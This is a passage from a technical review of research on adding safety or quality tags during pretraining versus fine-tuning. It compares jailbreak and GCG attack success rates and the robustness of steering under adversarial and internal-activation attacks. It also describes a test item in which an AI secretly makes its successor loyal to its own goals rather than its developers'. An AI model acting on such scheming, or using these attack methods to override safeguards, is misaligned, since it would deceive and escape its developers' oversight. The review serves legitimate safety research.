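Maini and colleagues compared early and late tagging by training one model with the warning tag in pretraining and another with the tag only in instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. They then fine-tuned both models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Benign fine-tuning like this uses no harmful data, but it can accidentally weaken safety behaviour.

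After the mathematics training, the model with early tags complied with about 8% of harmful test requests (the attack success rate), compared with about 30% for the model with late tags.

Instruction tuning included examples of refusals, and immediately after it even a model with standard pretraining complied with almost no harmful requests. A developer who tested at that point would see little benefit from safety measures in pretraining. The difference became clear after the mathematics training, so the result is mainly about how long safe behaviour lasts.

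### Did the two models differ in anything else?

The early-tagged model almost certainly had other advantages. Maini and colleagues also changed the pretraining data itself. They had a language model rewrite unsafe web pages with explanations of the risks, turn the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and turn those dialogues into educational articles about ethics. They measured how much each step helped, again after the mathematics training:

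| Pretraining data | Warning tag | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | None | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | None | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | None | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | None | 25.1% |
| The same, plus ethics articles | None | 20.0% |
| All of the above data | From pretraining, with Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |
| Standard pretraining | Only in instruction tuning | about 30% |

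The difference between 8% and 30% probably reflects both the timing of the tags and the safer data added in pretraining. The early-tagged model seems to have been trained on that data, because its 8% matches the result for the full method, which includes all of it. Maini and colleagues also say they tested different tag rates alongside the extra data, but they describe the late-tagged model as having standard pretraining. The extra data alone lowered the rate by 18.8 percentage points.

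Late tags lowered the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 38.8% to about 30%, a cut of 23%. The same proportional cut would lower the rate of a model pretrained with the safer data from 20.0% to about 15%. Early tags lowered it to 8.4%, so the late-tagged model would comply about twice as often as the early-tagged one, instead of the four times in the uncorrected comparison. This rough estimate assumes that the effects of the safer data and the late tags multiply, which nobody has tested.

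The early-tagged model also saw the tag in instruction tuning, where Maini and colleagues included some tagged answers to remind it of the tag's meaning. The experiment therefore compares tags in both stages with tags in the second stage only. It is also unclear from the description whether they used Safe Beam Search for the late-tagged model. If they used ordinary decoding, some of the gap comes from the decoding method. A cleaner test would pretrain two models on the same safer data, add the tag for only one, and use identical instruction tuning and decoding for both.

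### Starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining

Several of the same researchers later varied when in pretraining the safety interventions began, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and warning tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and used only text rated as safe until then. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

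They tested each model with Safe Beam Search and with ordinary sampling, which picks at random among the ten most likely next tokens and ignores the tag. The best starting point depended on the method:

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | around 20% | 0% |
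| Against optimised attacks | little difference | 20% or 60% |

The first three rows suggest that a developer who plans to use the tag should introduce it as early as possible. This makes sense because Safe Beam Search relies on the model's estimate of the tag's probability, and a model trained with the tag throughout has more chances to learn to estimate it correctly. Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using only the models' internal activity, and these worked best on the models trained with tags from the beginning.

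With ordinary sampling, training on safe text first did no harm and often helped. Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model may need to learn basic language and facts before it can learn lasting safe behaviour, but their experiments don't test this directly.

The last row of the table, which covers the GCG attack, is an exception to the advice to tag early. GCG is an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. With Safe Beam Search, models that started tagging at 20% or 60% resisted this attack much better than the one that started at 0%. The starting point that works best on ordinary harmful requests may therefore not protect best against a determined attacker.

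Starting early did not clearly reduce general ability. Models that started at 0%, 20% and 60% averaged 37.2%, 36.7% and 35.6% on seven benchmarks. Much of the difference came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where they scored 12.7%, 10.0% and 5.8%. With Safe Beam Search, models that started earlier refused slightly more harmless requests, but a larger share of their remaining answers was helpful.

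We can't tell from any of these models what fine-tuning alone can do. Even the one that started at 60% had 240 billion tokens of training left. That is a larger share of the total training budget than Korbak and colleagues used for tagging in the shorter of their two late-tagging runs.

### Too few tagged tokens, or bad behaviour learned first?

There are two main explanations for why late tags are weak. The model may see too little tagged text, or it may have already learned to produce unwanted text, a habit that fine-tuning only partly suppresses. In their forum post, Korbak and colleagues call the second explanation the Fresh Start Hypothesis, meaning that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. The developers of an existing model can fix a shortage of tagged text with more training, but if the problem is what the model learned first, they may have to start again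 from random weights.

Korbak and colleagues say they lack strong evidence for their hypothesis. Their main argument is that language models are slow to forget their training data, even while learning a new task, and that larger models forget less. But they note that those findings come from training that did not reward forgetting, whereas fine-tuning on tags trains the model to stop producing bad text after the good tag.

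The three models' scores for personal information give a small hint that the amount of tagged text isn't all that matters. Raising that amount fivefold, from 0.33 to 1.66 billion tokens, lowered the score by 22%. Doubling it to 3.32 billion lowered the score by a further 28%. If only the amount mattered, the fivefold increase should probably have helped more than the doubling. The larger drop came with the only model that had never trained without tags. However, three scores are very little evidence, and that model, which was trained from scratch, also had a higher learning rate, which could have the same effect.

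The results from Maini and colleagues are weaker support than they suggest for their conclusion that unsafe behaviour, once learned in pretraining, persists beneath later safety training. After the mathematics training, the model that had seen only safe text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, more than the model trained on unmodified web text. If persistence were the whole explanation, the model that had seen only safe text should have been the most robust, since it had the least to unlearn. Sam and colleagues likewise found that training on safe text throughout produced the least safe base model under ordinary sampling.

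The hypothesis may still hold for some kinds of behaviour. A model must learn what insults look like before it can write one, so a model trained only on polite text would rarely produce one. But a model can learn from harmless examples to do whatever a user asks, and then comply with harmful requests too. Early exposure to bad text could therefore matter a great deal for toxicity and much less for attack success rates.

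The experiments by Sam and colleagues support the first explanation, at least for decoding that uses the tag. Their models trained on safe text before the tags were added, so there was little bad behaviour to unlearn. Safe Beam Search still worked less well on ordinary harmful requests when the tags were added later, most likely because the models had trained less with the tag. The amount of training doesn't explain everything, though. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were often safer than the one that started at 0%, even though they had trained on less of the new data. Sam and colleagues cite this as evidence that timing itself matters.

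### An experiment that would separate them

One existing experiment comes close to testing the hypothesis. Korbak and colleagues trained two models on toxicity data, one with tags only in the first half of training and the other with tags only in the second, so the number of tagged tokens was equal. They published the two curves in an appendix without discussing them. The test is flawed because the model with early tags then trained on 1.66 billion tokens of untagged text. If it did badly, that might be because it had forgotten what the tags meant or had learned to write toxic text in the second half.

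A better test would start from the run with tags in the last 10% and change one thing at a time. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change to the late-tagging run | If only the amount of tagged text matters | If bad behaviour learned first is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unsafe text from the untagged 90% | No change | Fewer unwanted outputs |
| Spread the same amount of tagged text over the whole run | No change | Fewer unwanted outputs |
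| Continue until the model has seen 3.32 billion tagged tokens | It catches up with the model tagged throughout | It stays behind |

The third change would give the clearest answer. The late-tagged model would have seen as much tagged text as the early-tagged one and nearly twice as much text overall, so too little training could not explain a remaining gap. The first change is harder to interpret because removing unsafe text also changes what a model learns about such text, which may be why the models trained only on safe text did so badly. In all three, the tags should be ordinary words or tokens that exist from the start, so that the temporary drop caused by adding new tokens doesn't affect the result.

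Each of these runs would take a few hours on a single modern data-centre GPU. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 124 million parameters needs about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations for 3.32 billion tokens.

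## Does the answer change with larger models and many signals?

Larger models still benefit from labels added late, even after trillions of tokens of ordinary pretraining. With many signals, fine-tuning alone can produce strong control in ordinary use, but in the one direct comparison, attacks overrode this control far more easily than control trained from the start of pretraining. The evidence comes mainly from two 2026 studies. One measured capability in models with up to 12 billion parameters, using a single quality label, and the other steered a 3-billion-parameter model with 844 signals. Neither study varied only the timing of the labels.

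### Quality labels in larger models

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at NVIDIA, used conditional training to make models more capable rather than safer. An open language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated each document from 1 to 5 for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and conciseness. It then gave an overall score on the same scale and wrote a critique of one or two sentences. In most experiments, they converted the overall score to one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put that label in front of the document.

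The loss covered the label as well as the document, so the new model also learned which documents get which label. *Step 3.5 Flash* instead included the labels in the loss for only about 3.8 trillion tokens, on the assumption that the model had learned to use them by then.

Cui and colleagues trained models with 7.5 billion parameters on about 106 billion tokens of Dolmino, an open mixture of mathematics, code, web pages and other text. One pair of models started from random weights and another from a checkpoint that had already seen 95 billion tokens without labels. Only two collections of mathematics and code documents carried labels, and these supplied about 22% of the training tokens. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

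| Starting point | Standard training | Training with labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43.1 | 48.7 | 5.6 |
| Checkpoint at 95 billion tokens | 46.8 | 53.1 | 6.3 |

The second model saw labels only in the last 53% of its training, much like the run in which Korbak and colleagues added tags halfway. That run did worse than one with tags throughout, but here late labels helped at least as much as early ones. The final scores don't show which timing is better, because the second model had nearly twice as much training in total. Scores on individual benchmarks also vary a lot between runs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the standard model with the extra 95 billion tokens scored 29.7, while the standard model trained from scratch scored 35.8.

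When Cui and colleagues trained only on mathematics or only on code, labels let the model reach the same score with up to 2.8 times less compute, counting the compute used for the ratings. To test whether filtering would work as well, they trained models on only the top one, two or three levels of one mathematics collection, keeping the labels. Models trained on more levels did better. The model trained on only the top level began to get worse after about 10²¹ operations, probably because its documents were repeated too often.

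### Labels after trillions of tokens

In a harder test of late labelling, they used a model with 12 billion parameters that had already trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens. They continued training it on up to 34 billion tokens of either mathematics or code. This is less than 0.3% of the earlier training, which falls within the range that Korbak and colleagues give for typical fine-tuning. MATH is a set of competition problems, and MBPP is a set of short Python exercises:

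| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion tokens, no further training | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| Further standard training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Further training with labels | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 18 trillion tokens, no further training | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| Further standard training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Further training with labels | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

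Training with labels beat standard training in seven of the eight comparisons. Labels raised HumanEval scores by about 10 points at both checkpoints, but lowered the MBPP score by 4.7 points at the later one. The later checkpoint also lost mathematical ability under either method, though it lost less with labels, so a developer who wanted the best mathematics model would have done better to skip this training.

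Even so, a short run with labels substantially affected a model already trained on trillions of tokens without them. This is the best evidence that late labels can work at scale, but it covers only capability. Giving the right answer more often is enough to raise a benchmark score, but a safety tag also has to prevent rare failures, including those an attacker provokes. Cui and colleagues did not test their models under attack.

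### One label for five scores

Although the judge rates five qualities, a user of the labelled model can ask for only one overall level. For example, the judge gave one logic worksheet in the training data 5 for efficiency, 4 for educational value, 3 for style and for facts, and 2 for expertise, with an overall score of 3. An expert but badly written document could get the same overall score, so the model can't learn from the label to vary expertise and clarity separately.

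The label also proved an unreliable way to request quality. These results are for the model that continued from 95 billion tokens:

| Label in the prompt | Average of eight benchmarks | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 30.9 | 52.1 |
| Low | 46.6 | 21.2 | 61.5 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 | 32.4 | 61.5 |
| Medium | 52.2 | 39.9 | 61.3 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 | 41.2 | 59.9 |
| High | 51.7 | 43.9 | 59.4 |

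On GSM8K, each higher label raised the score, but on MBPP, "low" did as well as any other label. The headline average of 53.1 comes from the label that did best on these benchmarks. Cui and colleagues gave the standard model the same choice of labels, so the comparison is fair. But a user with a new task would not know in advance which label to pick.

The "high" label also had a side effect on MBPP. In the original version of the test, it cut the score from 49.6 to 21.8. The label had made the model choose more descriptive function names, and in 58% of its answers the name no longer matched the one the automatic tests expected. Cui and colleagues fixed this by putting the expected name in the prompt. In another experiment, on a different collection of code where only about 3.5% of documents had the top score, the "high" label made the model more likely to import software that was not installed.

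Without a label in the prompt, the model trained with labels only matched the standard one. This helps explain why Fan and colleagues found no benefit from a three-level quality score, which seems to conflict with the study. Their model averaged 46.6, against 46.7 for standard training, but they left the label empty when they tested it. Their finer scores did help under the same conditions, so a coarse label may be useful mainly when it is also in the prompt.

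Cui and colleagues also replaced the labels in front of documents with written critiques. A critique can mention several qualities at once, such as that a text is accurate but hard to follow, so it comes closer to conditioning on many signals. With critiques, the average score rose to 55.7, compared with 49.6 for a standard model that also received its best critique. But the researchers picked the critique that produced the highest benchmark scores out of 50 candidates. They did not check whether a model given a critique that praised accuracy and faulted clarity wrote accurate but unclear text.

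### Why a model may ignore a tag

The labels helped much less in supervised fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues tried three datasets, and the average score rose from 36.5 to 37.7, from 49.2 to 50.0 and from 43.7 to 45.4. The labelled models had already trained with labels on Dolmino, so these gains don't measure the effect of using labels only in fine-tuning.

Cui and colleagues suggest that the cause is the data. Developers choose fine-tuning examples carefully, so most are of similar quality and there is little for a label to distinguish. Information theory makes this more precise. Let C be the text so far, Y the text that comes next, and F the tag. The conditional entropy H(Y | C) is the lowest average loss a model can reach if it sees only the earlier text, and H(Y | C, F) is the lowest it can reach if it also sees the tag. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information:

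I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

Using the tag can lower the loss by at most the information it adds about the text being predicted, Y, beyond what the earlier text, C, provides. Castillo and colleagues prove that a model can get below H(Y | C) only if its predictions depend on the tag. If the earlier text already reveals everything the tag would, using the tag cannot lower the loss, and a model that ignores it does just as well in training as one that follows it.

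Suppose every sentence in a forum is either polite or insulting, and the tag always states which. Counting only the loss from predicting which kind comes next, the value of the tag depends on the earlier text:

| Text so far | Chance that the next sentence is an insult | Most that the tag can take off the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The first line of a thread | 50% | 0.69 |
| A few insults | 90% | 0.33 |
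| A long exchange of insults | 99% | 0.06 |

An ideal model would still follow a polite tag after a long exchange of insults. But only one in 100 training examples with that context has a polite tag, so the model gets little training on this case. An attacker can create this conflict between tag and context, as Korbak and colleagues' simulated attacker apparently did with its list of email addresses.

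The artificial-language experiments in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* show that a model can come to depend heavily on labels. The labels identified the grammatical rules used to produce each text, and the researchers tested the models without labels. Given the first five tokens of a text, a model trained with three labels completed it grammatically 7% of the time, compared with 81% for a model trained without labels. With ten tokens, which give more clues to the rules, the figures were 88% and 83%.

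A tag also can't provide more information than its entropy, which is low when nearly all examples have the same tag. Five equally common tags have an entropy of 1.61 nats, compared with 0.33 nats when 90% of examples have one tag and the rest have another. This fits the results of SteerLM, whose fine-tuning data contained answers of very mixed quality and whose ratings brought a much larger gain.

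To make the fine-tuning labels more informative, Cui and colleagues had the judge compare examples in pairs, with seven comparisons for each example, then ranked the examples and divided the ranking into five levels. On the dataset where they tried this, the average rose from 45.4 to 46.1. The wider spread of labels may not be the only reason for the increase, because they also gave the judge new criteria, including whether the final answer was correct.

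### How the 844-signal model works

Castillo and colleagues designed MANCELLE-3B, the model with a separate encoder for its labels, to make its tags informative. Each segment of roughly 256 tokens typically has a list of about a dozen features that are present, such as a subject or a style, and a similar number that are absent. The decoder, which generates the text, receives the encoder's output at every layer through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one network use information from another.

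Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

L = L_text + 0.1 · L_features

The first loss is the ordinary next-token loss, except that the prediction depends on the segment's features as well as the earlier text. The second trains the decoder to predict which of the 844 features will occur in the next segment. If q is the predicted probability of a feature, and b is 1 when the feature occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the loss for that feature is −[b · log q + (1 − b) · log(1 − q)], which the program averages over all the features.

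The second loss is necessary because features can't be extracted from text that hasn't been written yet. When the model writes, it predicts the features of the next segment and gives the most and least likely ones to its own encoder. These predictions come from the earlier text, so they add no information and don't make the model better at predicting ordinary text. But the user can steer the model by blending the predictions with a list of features for the desired concept, or by replacing them entirely.

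Castillo and colleagues spliced different documents together at 15% of the segment boundaries to make the context less informative. At these joins, the absent features were the ones that would have been most active in the original continuation. In a test with smaller models, this technique made steering about 12% stronger at the highest setting with no loss of fluency, but it did not clearly improve resistance to attacks.

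### What the 844 signals can control

The main tests steered the model toward concepts such as "loans and mortgages" and asked it unrelated questions. When asked why Kobe beef is so expensive, a steered model compared the price to the balance on a corporate loan. Another language model again gave the ratings, from 0 to 2. It matched human annotators 60% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators matched each other (54%).

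The control, which runs from 0 to 6, had a very uneven effect. The average score rose only from 0.27 at setting 0 to 0.29 at 2, then climbed to 0.57 at 4, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. At 6, the requested features completely replace the model's own predictions. A user who wanted a slight hint of a concept could use only a narrow part of the scale.

The model could also avoid a concept if the user reversed the signal for it. Castillo and colleagues built a tool that turns a written description into a list of features, but it handled negation badly. When they described the absence of a concept, the tool picked features related to that concept, and the model expressed the concept more strongly.

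These tests cover far more kinds of request than a good and a bad tag allow, but each one requests a single concept. Every concept uses many of the 844 features, but Castillo and colleagues did not test whether a user could set two concepts independently. The features also describe what a text is about and how it is written, not how good it is. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a model would handle a request for helpfulness 4 and verbosity 1.

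### Comparison with steering learned only in fine-tuning

Castillo and colleagues compared MANCELLE-3B with Pythia-2.8B, an open base model of similar size that had been trained on 300 billion tokens without their labels. They first taught Pythia to follow ordinary instructions, then trained two versions on 361,018 conversations in which each answer expresses a chosen concept. One version received the concept as a written instruction in its prompt, and the other received a list of features with levels, in the style of SteerLM. They trained MANCELLE-3B on the same conversations through its encoder.

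The table gives each model's score for expressing the concept in ordinary use, then the share of that score it kept in four tests with adversarial inputs. The attackers could see only the model's answers in the first two tests, but also had access to its internals in the last two.

| Measure | MANCELLE-3B | Pythia with written instruction | Pythia with feature list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in ordinary use | 1.31 | 1.61 | 1.13 |
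| Kept, prompts found by search | 92% | 85% | 73% |
| Kept, prompts from a trained attacker | 96% | 69% | 82% |
| Kept, optimised inputs with restrictions | 91% | 33% | 42% |
| Kept, optimised inputs without restrictions | 81% | 33% | 36% |

In ordinary use, the Pythia model with a written instruction expressed concepts more strongly than any other model in the study, although it learned to do so entirely in fine-tuning. Castillo and colleagues point out that it had an advantage in this test because the instructions had the same form as in its training. MANCELLE-3B was trained on features extracted from the answers themselves but tested on features derived from examples or a description of the concept.

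The fine-tuning data probably helped too. Each question usually appeared with up to three answers, each expressing a different concept, so the question alone did not determine which concept to use. By the mutual information argument, a model trained on such data has to use the condition. The researchers generated the answers with GPT-4.1 mini rather than the newer GPT-5.6 Luna because GPT-4.1 mini's answers to the same question differed more from one concept to another. Developers can therefore design the data to make a tag informative in fine-tuning as well as in pretraining.

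Under the mildest attack, the Pythia model with a written instruction still scored higher than MANCELLE-3B, at 1.41 against 1.23. The ranking changed under the hardest attack, where MANCELLE-3B scored 1.06 and the two Pythia models 0.56 and 0.44. An answer with no steering gets about 0.27, so even the Pythia models' low scores overstate how much of their steering was left. When 0.27 is subtracted from the scores before and after the attack, MANCELLE-3B kept about 77% of the effect of steering and the Pythia models about 20%.

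The advantage disappears when attackers can change more of the model's internals. MANCELLE-3B has extra internal inputs for each token that Pythia lacks, and Castillo and colleagues left these out of the hardest test to make the comparison even. When the attack could change these inputs too, the model kept only 28% of its score. Attacks that directly altered the model's activity weakened its steering about as much as they weakened methods added after training. The separate channel therefore offers little protection against someone who has a copy of the model and can modify it as it runs.

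### Timing, architecture or data

MANCELLE-3B and Pythia differ in more than when they learned to follow the signals. Pythia has no separate encoder, so it receives its instructions in the same input as the attacker's text. MANCELLE-3B trained repeatedly on the same 54 billion tokens of educational web pages, while Pythia trained on the Pile. The encoder alone might account for MANCELLE-3B's resistance to attacks. Castillo and colleagues mention a method that adds a separate route for system prompts to an already trained model while keeping the rest frozen, but they did not test it. Adding their own encoder to Pythia in fine-tuning would show how much of the advantage depends on pretraining.

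The comparison at about 400 million parameters removes the difference in pretraining data. In ordinary use, the small MANCELLE model scored 1.51. The ordinary model of the same size scored 0.76 with a written instruction and 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned it separately for each concept. One other method reached 1.43, but it made the text almost unreadable. The ordinary models looked about as robust as MANCELLE when measured by the share of the score kept under attack, because they had little steering to lose. The case for MANCELLE at this size therefore rests on its higher scores after the attacks.

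This controlled comparison of small models leaves out the most relevant alternative, an ordinary model fine-tuned to follow a concept stated in its prompt. That method did best in ordinary use at the larger size, but the larger experiment doesn't control for the data. Neither experiment therefore compares conditioning learned in pretraining with a strong version learned in fine-tuning while controlling for the data.

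The early approach also has a cost in general ability. ChatCORE averages six tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and spelling, after rescaling each so that random guessing scores zero:

| Size | MANCELLE | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 billion parameters | 0.317 | 0.338 (Pythia) |
| About 400 million parameters | 0.154 | 0.221 |

Castillo and colleagues attribute the larger model's loss to repeated data. Repetition can't explain most of the much bigger loss in the smaller model, because both models at that size went through their data only two or three times. The parameters MANCELLE uses for its encoder can't explain most of it either, since an ordinary model with the same decoder but no encoder, and so only 286 million parameters, still scored 0.213. A more likely cause is that MANCELLE has to guess its own features when nobody supplies them, and a wrong guess can mislead it.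 If so, the loss should shrink as models get better at predicting their own features, which would fit the smaller gap at 3 billion parameters.

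## Does control learned in pretraining survive ordinary post-training?

Some control learned in pretraining survives ordinary post-training. Behaviour learned in pretraining can outlast supervised fine-tuning and preference training, usually in a weaker form, and labels can keep working if the fine-tuning data also contain them. There is much less evidence about labels that are absent from the post-training data. No published study seems to have tested pretrained labels after RLHF, or checked whether several of them still work independently after any kind of post-training.

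### Three kinds of persistence

Suppose a model learns a politeness tag and a length tag in pretraining, and a developer then fine-tunes it on ordinary conversations. The model may still be polite when no tag is set. It may still become politer or ruder when someone sets the politeness tag. And it may still let users combine the tags, for example to get a blunt but long answer.

Post-training can break any one part of this control while preserving another. For example, it might make every answer polite, which would preserve the polite default but leave the politeness tag with no effect. Or each tag might still work alone, but a request for a blunt, long answer might produce a polite one because the fine-tuning data contained no long, blunt answers.

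### Default behaviour after preference training

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied only default behaviour, changing what models read about AI without using tags. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or, in other versions, badly. The test had 2,671 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose between giving it the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the AI's own.

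Every model then went through the same post-training, which began with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, without a separate reward model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column shows results with a system prompt that describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

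| Synthetic documents | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Good AI, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Good AI, last 9% of training | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Good AI, last 1 billion tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Bad AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Bad AI, last 1 billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

Including documents about AI behaving well throughout pretraining reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, compared with ordinary pretraining. Most of this 36-point gap survived post-training, with 22 to 29 points remaining, depending on the system prompt. The effect also held on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had generated no matching documents.

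Bad behaviour didn't persist in the same way. After post-training, the model that had read about bad AI throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make such behaviour easier for post-training to target. A disposition learned in pretraining can therefore affect the final model without pushing it in the original direction.

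The documents also did not have to come early. A model trained on them only in the last billion tokens changed much more in post-training, but it finished almost level with the model trained on them throughout, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. The worse result for documents in the last 9% of training has no obvious explanation, and each figure comes from a single training run.

The post-training was also a mild test of whether the control survives, because its safety examples mostly concerned toxic text and dangerous requests. They provided little training signal to change the model's choices about deception or power. OLMo 2 7B, an open model trained without these documents, made misaligned choices 17.3% of the time without a system prompt and 7.7% with one. It differs in many other ways, but its scores suggest that good ordinary training can achieve similar rates.

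### When fine-tuning has to match

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), the default behaviour survived only partly when post-training did not match it. The researchers inserted a short first-person reflection into about 10% of pretraining documents. Each reflection follows a marker for the assistant, judges the preceding text by a written constitution, and cites relevant articles.

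They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They included the reflections throughout pretraining for one model, and included the same reflections only in the last stage for another. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train both on 300,000 conversations in which a language model had rewritten the answers to express the same persona.

On moral dilemmas that the training did not target, the early model was about 19 percentage points better than the late one at avoiding risky choices. With smaller models and 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 4 points. But the late model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

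Minder and colleagues also tested whether the assistant could retain something from pretraining without fine-tuning on it. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then counted how often the final model still cited it. Averaged over five articles, the early model cited the removed article at 21% of its usual rate. A model with standard pretraining never did, because it had never been trained on the articles. Some of what the early model learned in pretraining therefore survived, but most of its citations depended on fine-tuning examples.

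The researchers also fine-tuned the models on the original answers to the same prompts, which is closer to what an ordinary developer would do. The early model's particular advantage on the dilemmas did not appear with those answers, only with answers that matched the persona. Using the same assistant marker in both stages made little difference to this advantage. Constitution following and jailbreak resistance depended much less on whether the answers matched the persona.

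Later training on chemistry texts weakened the values of all the models, but the early ones stayed ahead. It also made all of them easier to jailbreak, and early reflections did not clearly protect against this.

### Keeping annotations through fine-tuning

Labels are more likely to keep working if the fine-tuning data include them but don't teach the model which ones to choose. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a different problem, the loss of variety after fine-tuning. When asked for a story, a base model may write about many places and characters, while a fine-tuned one reuses a few. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the variety of stories increased with model size for base models but generally decreased for fine-tuned ones.

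Let x be a prompt, y an answer, and z a description of what the answer is about. The probability of an answer is then

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all descriptions. The factor p(z | x) is the choice of subject, and p(y | x, z) is the way the model writes about it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both. If 80% of the stories in the fine-tuning data take place in villages, the model learns to set its stories in villages as well as how to answer a request for one.

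Annotation-anchored training aims to change only the second factor. It works in three stages:

1. In pretraining, a language model describes each chunk of a document with short annotations, such as "topic: family relationships" or "location: Baghdad". These go in front of the chunk, so the new model learns to predict both the annotations and the text.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, each answer's annotations go between the prompt and the answer, but the loss leaves them out. The model learns to use them without learning the narrow range of subjects in the fine-tuning data.
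3. At run time, the model writes its own annotations after the prompt, then an answer to fit them. The user sees only the answer.

Leaving the annotations out of the loss doesn't fully protect them, because the same parameters produce annotations and answers. Springer and colleagues also found that the format needed some reinforcement, so they included the field names, but not their values, in the loss for 0.3% of the examples.

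They trained models of three sizes and measured variety in stories by the entropy of eight features, including genre, location and the main character's name. Higher figures mean more variety:

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Base model with annotations | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| Standard pretraining and fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
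| Annotations in both stages | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotations only in fine-tuning | – | 7.06 | – |
| Annotations in both stages, skipped at run time | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The method closed about 85% of the gap between the standard fine-tuned model and its base model at the largest size, 56% at the middle size and 73% at the smallest. The annotated models' average scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were within about 1.5 points of the standard models'. A language model also rated the stories as more varied at the same quality.

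Skipping the annotations at run time removed nearly all the benefit, and at the two smaller sizes the stories became less varied than the standard model's. So fine-tuning had narrowed the model's answers, but the annotations remained varied and the answers still depended on them.

Dropping the annotations from pretraining lowered the score less than Springer and colleagues suggest. They describe the result as close to standard fine-tuning, but its score of 7.06 is about 40% of the way from standard fine-tuning (6.64) to the full method (7.67). The comparison also changes both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning loss. A model that has never seen annotations can't write them unless fine-tuning teaches it to, so the loss in this run included them. The model therefore learned the narrow choice of subjects that the full method is designed to avoid.

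The study has no run that uses annotations in pretraining and omits them in fine-tuning. Such a run would be the closest to ordinary post-training and would show whether the model can still use its annotations after a long period without them.

### What happens when later training omits the labels?

An experiment with safety labels by Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Safe Data*, comes closer to this case. They added a label after every segment of up to about 100 words to mark the segment as safe or as a particular kind of unsafe text. They kept the labels in supervised fine-tuning, so the finished model labels its own answer as it writes and stops if it writes an "unsafe" label.

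A 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned the labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning recognised 91% of unsafe answers, while one of the same size that learned them only in fine-tuning recognised 80%. The second model raised slightly fewer false alarms, but it stopped labelling faster when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful answers.

In the main tests of further fine-tuning, the researchers used two aids to help the model retain its labels. They mixed about 30 of the earlier labelled examples into the new data and started each answer with the marker that opens a label. Removing both aids raised the attack success rate from 0% to 20.75% after training on mathematics problems, and from 7% to 79.5% after training on harmful answers.

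Because Li and colleagues removed both aids together, we can't tell from these figures how much the model had forgotten. It may still have recognised unsafe text but no longer started a label without the marker. A developer could fix that by changing the prompt, whereas a model that had forgotten what the labels mean would need more training.

### Which kinds of persistence have researchers tested?

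In the annotation and safety-label experiments, the model writes the labels itself. The clearest evidence about user-set conditions comes from MANCELLE-3B, which Castillo and colleagues could still steer after supervised fine-tuning that included steered conversations. Maini and colleagues also kept some tagged examples in instruction tuning.

| Study | Post-training | Default behaviour | Use of tags or labels | Several tags set independently |
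|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | SFT and DPO | Persisted, but weaker | No tags | No tags |
| Minder and colleagues | SFT | Persisted, partly dependent on matching answers | Not tested | Not tested |
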